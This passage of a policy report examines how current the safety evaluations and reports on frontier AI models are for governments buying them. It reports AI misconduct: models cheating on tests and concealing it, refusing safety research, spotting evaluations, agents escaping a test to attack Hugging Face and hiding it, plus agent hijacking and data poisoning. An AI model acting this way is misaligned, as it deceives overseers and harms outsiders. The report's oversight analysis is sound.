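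In preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model often said it thought it was being tested, and a model that thinks so may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo concluded that it would learn little about the model's alignment (whether it reliably pursues the aims its developers intend) without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take a long time and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic published a summary that Apollo had helped write, which stated that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

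Twenty business days from Monday 26 January would have ended on 20 February, 15 days after the launch. Apollo didn't say whether that would have been long enough. But the case shows how a launch date can determine what a card contains, because Anthropic released the model before the experiments that might have settled the question were ready.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failed attempt, since leaving it out would have made the card look tidier. A hurried official could still misread the card, because its contents page lists "External testing from Apollo Research" alongside the sections on UK AISI and another tester, Andon Labs. Someone counting outside testers from that page would include Apollo, even though it supplied no assurance.

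UK AISI had only three working days to test Opus 4.6, but it produced usable results because it could run a prepared set of tests and compare the model with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. It found no attempts to sabotage AI safety research. Opus 4.6 refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5, and mentioned being evaluated in 2.3%, compared with 11.0%. However, when asked to pick out the test from two conversations, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, up from 72%.

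Apollo found that the model often talked about being tested, while UK AISI found that it seldom did but was good at spotting a test when asked. The two used different tests, which may explain the difference. A reader with only one of these accounts would be misled about how far to trust the model's good behaviour.

### What a punctual card can tell its reader

A short test is much better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. SecureBio needed only eight days to find that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on a 322-question test of practical virology, higher than every human expert who had taken it. More testing is unlikely to make that finding less worrying.

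SecureBio's evidence on safeguards is weaker. Three of its scientists spent a total of about 22 hours talking to the two versions. The model usually refused to give practical help with dangerous work, but rewording a request sometimes weakened the refusals. SecureBio didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get round them, and it says it is uncertain whether they would hold. An official who reads only that the refusals were "relatively robust" would miss this limit, which is the most important one on the finding.

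UK AISI attaches similar caveats to its result on sabotage. It found no sabotage in three days' work, but it tried a limited number of scenarios, and Opus 4.6 might sabotage research very rarely or only when confident that nobody would catch it. The result is therefore a poor basis for claiming that the model never sabotages research.

Cards differ in how much they disclose about testing. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gives the dates of SecureBio's tests but not those of CAISI's biology tests. OpenAI reports that the CAISI tests didn't indicate a broad increase in abilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 trained without refusals. Without the dates or a fuller account, an outside reader can't judge how thorough CAISI's tests were.

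Extra days of testing might sometimes not be enough. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure robust. It independently concluded that the model was not far beyond others of its time, but much of its evidence came from OpenAI, including the company's own benchmark scores. METR also relied on the general trend in AI progress.

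METR also warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone after OpenAI's review.

### Assessing the company instead of the launch

METR has been trying another approach with its Frontier Risk Report, which assesses companies periodically, whether or not a launch is coming. It reportedly piloted the report with four developers in early 2026. The pilot included a questionnaire, and OpenAI later gave METR updated answers to its key claims for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Testers who already know how a company monitors its models can use a short window before launch to examine what has changed.

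The larger gain is the chance to investigate questions that no test of a single model can settle. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected such incidents and shared them. A later model that misbehaved less might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't show which is true, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Such access would be difficult to arrange in the week before a launch.

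In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an outside review by METR, drew on confidential material from the company and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that claim. A government reading only the launch card would have had a harder time finding this weakness.

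A periodic report gives less detail about the model that a ministry is about to buy. Anthropic's argument covered models up to the capability of Opus 4.6, so a stronger successor would need a new argument. If a company published an assessment every six months and released a model every month or two, three to six models would appear between editions. METR discovered GPT-5.6 Sol's unusual rate of cheating by testing that model, so a periodic report finished before the model existed could not have included this finding.

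Company assessments should therefore supplement launch testing rather than replace it. A health ministry could use one months before a purchase to decide whether a supplier handles serious risks competently. The ministry would still need tests of the model itself to learn whether a new version is more likely than the last to take risky actions without permission.

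## How soon after release do government institutes publish their findings?

None of the publicly released models listed below had a report from UK AISI or CAISI on release day. The fastest report came two days after release, and reports typically take about three weeks. Most frontier models never get a report, including some that an institute tested before launch.

### Thirteen reports in two years

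The table covers reports since November 2024 in which either institute gives results for a named model. The British dates come mainly from the list of posts on UK AISI's website and the American ones from NIST. "Cyber" means finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks. An asterisk marks a commonly reported detail that needs checking against the institute's or developer's own page.

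| Model (developer) | Institute | Public release | Report published | Lag in days | Subjects | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | Both | 22 Oct 2024 | 19 Nov 2024 | 28 | Biology, cyber, software, safeguards* | Yes |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Both | 5 Dec 2024* | 18 Dec 2024 | 13 | Biology, cyber, software* | Yes |
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | CAISI | 20 Jan to 21 Aug 2025* | 30 Sep 2025 | 40 to 253 | Cyber, software, security, censorship, cost | No |
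| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AISI | 5 Aug, 29 Sep and 24 Nov 2025* | 26 Nov 2025 | 113, 58 and 2 | Alignment | Yes for Opus 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | CAISI | 6 Nov 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | 36 | Cyber, software, science, maths, censorship | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | UK AISI | None at the time | Apr 2026 | – | Cyber | – |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | UK AISI | 23 Apr 2026* | 30 Apr 2026 | 7 | Cyber | Not stated |
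| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | CAISI | By 30 Apr 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 1 or more | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, maths, cost | No |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) and V4 Pro | UK AISI | 16 Jun 2026 (GLM-5.2) | Between 7 and 21 Jul 2026 | 21 to 35 | Cyber | No |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | CAISI | 16 Jun 2026 | 17 Jul 2026 | 31 | Cyber, software, science, maths, agent security, safeguards | No |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Both | 16 Jul 2026 | 23 Jul 2026 | 7 | Cyber | No |
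| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | UK AISI | From 3 Sep 2026* | 28 Sep 2026 | 25 at most | Alignment (unsanctioned attacks) | Yes* |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra again (OpenAI) | UK AISI | About 17 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | About 14 | Cyber | Yes |

Ten of the 13 reports have a usable lag between model release and publication. Measured from the release of the newest model in each report, the lags range from 2 to 40 days, with a median of about 20. Institutes published 2 to 28 days after release for models they are known to have tested beforehand, and 7 to 40 days after release for the Chinese models with known dates, which they tested only after release. Early access probably helps institutes publish sooner, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

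Some of the starting dates are debatable. OpenAI had offered o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, since September 2024, and the report on o1 came about three months after that. GPT-6 Astra went to selected organisations first, so its lag from public release may be a few days shorter than 25 days. Mythos Preview has no lag because Anthropic withheld it from the public. UK AISI published its results on the model the week after the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The date for the GPT-5.5 report comes from Digital Today.

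The table leaves out UK AISI's post of 23 October 2026 on another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, because the post is an investigation of an accident. AI agents acted against real people and organisations during one of the institute's own cyber tests.

The two joint reports of 2024 followed an agreement that April between the British and American institutes to test models together and share access to them. CAISI hasn't published an evaluation of an American model since. The two institutes next reported together in July 2026, on Kimi K3.

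The newest entry is about Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI built as its hardest cyber test. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders, the models ran with their safeguards off, and a misconfigured router gave them an easier start than the institute intended.

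The institute said that its Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time it was used (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). If every new flagship model passes a test, it can't be used to compare them, so the next informative report may have to wait until the institute has built a harder one.

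### Why a tested model can lack a report at release

The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks on the model's safeguards. The most thorough studies take several weeks. To save time, staff design the experiments and draft the report before they receive the model.

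If a developer hands over a model one week before launch, the automated stage ends between launch day and one week later. A manual stage would move the end to between one and three weeks after launch. The institute then has results for the developer but may not have prepared anything for the public.

Institutes tell the developer first because it can fix what the testers find, and publishing security flaws before they are fixed would help attackers more than ministries. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later found two security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could control the systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI published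 its account on 12 September, about eight weeks after the product's launch.

The home government also receives findings before publication. The British prime minister had the GPT-6.2 Astra findings before his statement on AI on Monday 30 November, the day before they were published, according to Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations and had helped review the test network, published its own advice alongside the findings.

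According to NIST, evaluators from across the US government can take part in CAISI's tests. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to support evaluation during federal procurement. A US department may therefore have evidence about a model that a foreign ministry considering the same purchase never sees.

Some findings are made public on release day in the developer's system card. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. An official who finds no institute report can look there next, though a summary of a few lines rarely shows how thoroughly the institute searched.

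No deadline forces either institute to publish. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, and CAISI's duties aren't written into law.

### Kimi K3 in seven days

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the release, on 23 July. On Moonshot's timetable, network defenders had up to four days to read the assessment before anyone could download the weights.

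The institutes tested how well K3 attacks software and how far it gets in a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these attacks. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Publishing this quickly limited the assessment. The institutes labelled it preliminary, covered only cyber ability, and ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. K3's overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. On that benchmark, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

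Reports that take longer to publish cover more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports whether attackers could hijack the model when it works as an agent, and how readily it answers sensitive biological questions. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking came out 36 days after the model's release, which left time to include adoption data. After a month, people had downloaded the model only a tenth as often as they had DeepSeek R1 a month after its own release.

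The institutes don't explain why GLM-5.2 scores 21.4% on the exploit benchmark in its own assessment but 24% in the K3 report. They updated the K3 report on 12 August without noting what had changed, so anyone who relied on the July text would need to compare the two versions.

Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that K3 escaped from a testing environment in August. The July report did not address whether the model stays within limits when nobody asks it to attack.

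Although the report published seven days after K3's release was narrow, it was useful to a government worried about attacks on its networks, because K3's one complete attack was enough to show that the model could carry one out. A ministry that wanted to use K3 learned much less from the report.

Thorough reports can also be delayed after testing ends. CAISI (2026) completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it on 17 July, day 31. Norland's health ministry decides on day 40 and needs 10 days to read the report, so its margin is 40 − 31 − 10 = −1 day. If CAISI had published on completion, the margin would have been 40 − 22 − 10 = 8 days.

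### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the developer's own figures

According to DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and found it closer in capability to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, where V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. V4 Pro fell further behind on tests that DeepSeek hadn't featured. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. This gap could appear even if everything DeepSeek reported was true. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more useful. Private questions mostly avoid this problem.

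CAISI combines its results with a method adapted from the marking of exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

CAISI uses many models' results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four.

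The estimated lag depends on which tests are included. In July, UK AISI used only cyber tasks and found GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models. CAISI estimated an overall lag of eight months, giving cyber tasks only a fifth of the weight.

A foreign government might discount an American agency's evaluation of a Chinese model. In CAISI's press release on its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1, the Commerce Secretary said that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to its tests for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look bad. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Some doubt will remain because outsiders can't rerun the private tests.

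GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. Z.ai ranked the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench and equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. A ministry comparing prices needs this kind of correction, because a cheap model is a worse deal if it only performs as well as the previous year's models.

### Which models and risks have no report

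Only three of the 20 releases compared earlier have been the subject of an institute report: DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. CAISI has also compared Chinese models with GPT-5 and Opus 4, and UK AISI has published comparisons of several models at once, which may cover others among the 20. A few of the 17 without their own report, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, weren't their developers' strongest models, so an institute could reasonably have skipped them.

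That explanation doesn't account for why none of the 13 reports is about a model from Google, Meta or xAI. Google says that UK AISI tested Gemini 2.5, so at least one model without a report was still tested. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and published five of the reports in the table, only two of which were on American models.

Coverage of risks is just as uneven. Eleven of the 13 reports deal with cyber ability, and five deal with nothing else. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports, for example, that UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on 95 hacking challenges and that the model solved 71.4% of those at expert level. Only the two joint reports of 2024 measured biological abilities that might matter for weapons. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 tested whether the model refuses sensitive biological questions, not how capable it is in biology.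 Two reports concern alignment, and none tests whether models help with chemical weapons.

Evidence on the neglected subjects exists, but it is hard to use when buying a model. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 draws on two years of tests, including some in chemistry and biology. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes AI systems that help non-experts succeed at laboratory work, but doesn't name the systems. In October 2026 Scale AI released a chemistry test developed with the American centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve harmful ends. Those results come from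 a contractor, and the centre hasn't issued its own assessment based on them.

### Why the institutes hold back

UK AISI limits what it publishes mainly because its staff see unreleased products and learn how to get harmful help from models and remove their safeguards. The institute gives each major company and each pre-release test a code name and limits access to staff who need it. It also wants to avoid revealing its full methods. Scale's head of policy says models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a published test soon stops being a useful measure.

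These are good reasons to leave out attack methods and test questions, but much weaker reasons to say nothing about a model that is already on sale. After launch, the model's existence is no longer a commercial secret, and an institute could state which version it tested, when, and for which risks without helping anyone misuse it.

CAISI's reports since 2024 are all on Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directs the centre to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. Evaluating a model is also easier when its weights are public.

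In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the president's new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Internal testing continued. The order gives a larger role to agencies that work in secret. It sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and gives the director of the National Security Agency a say in when to share the assessments (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Developers who offer early access do so under nondisclosure terms, reproduced in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and rules out mandatory licences for new models (Axios, 2026, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*),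 so it doesn't create a public permit that a foreign government could look up.

In late June, Republican senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, which he said would help developers of models and tests (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Despite the halt, CAISI released reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, but no later evaluation of a named model is known. On 24 November, NIST still listed GLM-5.2 as the centre's latest news. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre's officials now report informally to a White House office, and critics fear someone could alter or mute the findings to suit the industry.

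In December 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship and found that it agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. The centre's later reports on Chinese models have no such figures, and the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) records Khanna's request for information about their disappearance. A ministry choosing a model to answer citizens' questions would want the figures. Security can justify withholding details of how a model attacks a network, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of censorship results, which wouldn't help anyone break into one.

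## How old is the evidence in the International AI Safety Report?

Unlike the institutes' evaluations, the *International AI Safety Report* is usually out long before a ministry has to decide, but its evidence predates the model in question. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, when its evidence was about two months old. By 4 December 2026 that evidence was just over a year old, and there was no sign of a newer edition.

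### Five publications and their cut-offs

The series consists of an interim report, two full reports and two shorter "Key Updates". The table measures each document's age from its stated cut-off. For the three without one, it uses the most recent datable item in the text, so their evidence may be more recent than the table suggests. An asterisk again marks a commonly reported date that needs checking.

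| Edition | Published | Cut-off or newest datable item | Age on publication (days) | Age on 4 Dec 2026 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024* | AlphaFold 3, a biology model from 8 May 2024* | 9 or less | 940 or less |
| First report | 29 Jan 2025 | Writing ended 5 Dec 2024 | 55 | 729 |
| First Key Update | 15 Oct 2025 | Test results as of August 2025 | 75 or less | 490 or less |
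| Second Key Update | 25 Nov 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 29 Sep 2025* | 57 or less | 431 or less |
| Second report | 3 Feb 2026 | Evidence published before December 2025 | 65 | 369 |

The publication dates come from Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) and the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026).

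Writing on the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) ended on 5 December 2024, 55 days before the report was published. In that time, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them at the front of the report. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He also mentioned DeepSeek's R1, released nine days before the report, and warned readers that AI had gained capabilities since his colleagues assessed the risks.

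The second report's examples of language models include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which was released 12 days before the report's cut-off. But much of the evidence in a synthesis is older than its cut-off. For example, the first Key Update, published in October 2025, cites an estimate for 2024 that AI wrote 30% of the Python functions contributed by American open-source programmers.

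Review takes up much of the two months between cut-off and publication. For the second report, outside specialists read early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to the countries' nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups, and worked through their comments. The interim report was produced more quickly, with less outside input. Bengio (2024) writes in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the team finished it within about six months of the Bletchley Park summit, with no input from companies and little from civil society. He acknowledges that it left out many important issues or covered them only briefly. Cutting the two months would probably mean giving up some of the review.

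The report's publication schedule also depends on diplomatic summits. The interim report came out for the Seoul summit, the first full report for the Paris summit and the second for the India summit. Developers don't schedule their model launches around these meetings.

### The models it missed

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of model capability. It reportedly found that the lead on this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader held first place for about seven weeks. At that pace, the model leading at the second report's evidence cutoff would probably have lost first place before publication, and the lead would have changed about seven times by 4 December.

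That figure probably overstates how fast the evidence goes out of date, since a new model can top the index by a small margin without behaving very differently from the previous leader. But it leaves out cheaper models that never lead the index, which a ministry may well buy.

Two strong models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, came out two days after the second report. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Google has released Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash. The Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are also newer than the report. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter issue from July, covered GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 together. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after limiting a preview to "trusted partners" at the US government's request.

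### What the Key Updates changed

The writers introduced Key Updates because they had concluded that a yearly report was too slow. In the foreword to the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note that significant changes can happen within months, "sometimes weeks". In an opinion piece quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), they wrote that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report".

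The Key Updates supplied newer evidence, but only late in the 370 days between full reports. The first came out after 259 days, the second 41 days later, and the new full report 70 days after that. Without the updates, an official reading on 2 February 2026 would have had evidence up to 424 days old. With them, the official had some capability results from August 2025, which were five to six months old. The evidence was still 314 days old by the time the first update appeared.

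Each update also covered only part of the field. The October update covered capabilities and their implications for certain risks, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards and risk management. Readers who wanted new evidence on whether safeguards work had to wait 300 days.

The second report does not seem to have had any Key Updates of its own. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *Second key update* (2025), revised on 1 June 2026, still mentioned only two since January 2025. There also seems to be no public date for a third full report in 2027. Officials may want to check both points on the series' website, because a new edition would change the ages given here.

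An old edition can also look new. An undated article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, describes the 2026 report as "released at Daystar University". Someone at that event could easily have assumed the evidence was just as recent.

### Findings that last and findings that don't

The International AI Safety Report has sorted risks into the same three groups since May 2024: malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, such as false medical advice; and systemic risks, such as job losses. A hospital administrator could still use the 2024 list to check that a safety review hasn't missed a whole category of risk.

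The report's judgements about how serious each risk is have changed a great deal. The May 2024 edition found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. The February 2026 edition reported that an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in their operations. An official who relied on the 2024 edition to judge the level of risk would have been seriously misled within two years.

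Findings about safeguards seem to last longer because they concern weaknesses that many models share. The November 2025 update discusses prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model text designed to get round its safeguards. Developers' own figures showed such attacks succeeding slightly less often over time, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. In one experiment, researchers needed only 250 malicious documents in the training data to make a model misbehave when it received certain prompts. The exact rates will differ for newer models, but a ministry would be unwise to assume that a model released in late 2026 is free of these weaknesses unless the developer can show it.

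Some of the most useful findings for a government without testers concern the limits of the tests. Bengio and colleagues warned in October 2025 that most evaluations are only in English and may overestimate a model's abilities in other languages. A ministry whose citizens speak another language should therefore give less weight to the scores in a system card, even if the card is recent. The second report adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

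Figures for what the best models can do go out of date fastest. In October 2025, the International AI Safety Report said that leading systems could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person just over two hours. The following summer, METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours. METR doesn't consider that estimate robust, but even a much smaller gain would make the older figure a poor guide to what the newer model can do.

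The statement on loss of control shows how an old finding can mislead even if it remains true. The February 2026 report states that current systems lack the capabilities to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way for people to regain it. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI regained control, so the incident may not contradict the report's wording. But officials who relied on that statement for reassurance in December would have missed important evidence that had appeared since the report.

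### A ministry choosing one model

Suppose the health ministry of Norland, the invented country from earlier, must decide on 4 December whether hospitals may use GPT-6.2 Astra. It allows 10 days to read the second report, which is fast for about 220 pages. The decision margin is 304 − 10 = 294 days, much longer than for any institute's evaluation. However, the report's evidence ends 352 days before the public could use the model.

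The ministry can use the report to write its questions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The ministry can ask whether GPT-6.2 Astra has such safeguards and who has tried to break them. Only OpenAI or someone who has tested the model can answer.

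A newer edition would describe the current risks better, but the ministry still couldn't tell from it whether this model is acceptable. That depends partly on what the hospital wants to use the model for, since drafting appointment letters requires much less assurance than suggesting doses.

### The UN panel and the Frontier AI Trends Report

Two other bodies publish broad assessments that governments can read for free. One is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa. The other is UK AISI, which publishes the Frontier AI Trends Report.

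| Publication | Latest edition | Days since publication on 4 Dec 2026 | Next edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | 3 Feb 2026 | 304 | No known date |
| UN panel's annual report | 1 Jul 2026 (preliminary) | 156 | Due for a meeting in May 2027 |
| UN panel's thematic reports | 21 Sep 2026 | 74 | As issues arise |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | Dec 2025 | 338 to 368 | No known date |

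The UN's preliminary report is about five months newer than the second *International AI Safety Report* and covers more subjects. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page, it covers seven domains, including health, education, human rights and child safety, so officials buying software for schools may find it more relevant. Its central warning, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, agrees with the second *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio helped to lead both reports, so the agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

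The panel also schedules its reports around diplomatic meetings. The preliminary report came out five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and the next is due to inform the second dialogue, in New York. Mila reports that the co-chairs see the document as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries with no AI developers.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is based on UK AISI's own tests, so the institute didn't have to wait for other researchers to publish. It came out in December 2025, just after the cut-off for the second *International AI Safety Report*, even though UK AISI also houses that report's secretariat. This made it the newer source for a few months, but by December 2026 it was also older than every model in the list above.

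The UN panel's thematic reports are the fastest of these formats. The first, published on 21 September 2026, covers the attack on Hugging Face, which ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) dates to between May and July. The panel says the agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were unauthorised, then carried them out and tried to hide them. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel argues that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents.

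One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the panel published findings about a named model 74 days after GPT-5.6 opened to the public. At that point, no update to the *International AI Safety Report* had mentioned the model. But the agents broke out during an internal cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had not released the second model. A hospital can learn from the thematic report why it shouldn't leave agents unsupervised, but not how often the version available to buy gives patients wrong advice.

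## How soon after a release does a government face pressure to adopt?

In Europe, the pressure can begin on the day of public release, because developers now usually release models there and in the United States at the same time. It can begin earlier, since some governments have contracts to receive whatever the developer releases next.

### Availability in the EU and the UK

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), measures how often developers release AI later in the EU and the UK than in the US. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. The study has not been formally peer reviewed.

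Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, or about 41 and 26 releases. The total is close to the 68 cases whose causes the researchers examined, so a model held back in both markets seems to count twice. Meta held back the largest share, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

Delays to the best models are much rarer. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web app of Claude 3 Opus. European software companies could still build products on the model from the first day through Anthropic's developer interface. A hospital could therefore have used Claude 3 Opus through a supplier's product before its staff could open the Claude website.

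GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. GovAI relied on public sources, so it may have overcounted regulation if companies blamed regulators for their own problems. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused delays. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) also stresses this point. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only ten of the 96 months studied, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026.

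John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to count such delays as a drawback when they design rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). But a delay can help a government that is waiting for evidence. Seventy-one days is longer than any of the 2-to-40-day lags measured earlier for institute reports, so if an institute had written a report, EU officials could have read it before the public had the web app.

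Governments can no longer count on a delay before a new model reaches their country. GovAI found no publicly released model that developers delayed or withheld from the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. Few other countries have comparable data. An official in Nairobi or Lima would have to check each developer's list of supported countries, product by product.

The American government has since shown that it can interrupt access to a model worldwide. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for three days, going by the commonly reported release date. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after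 a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July.

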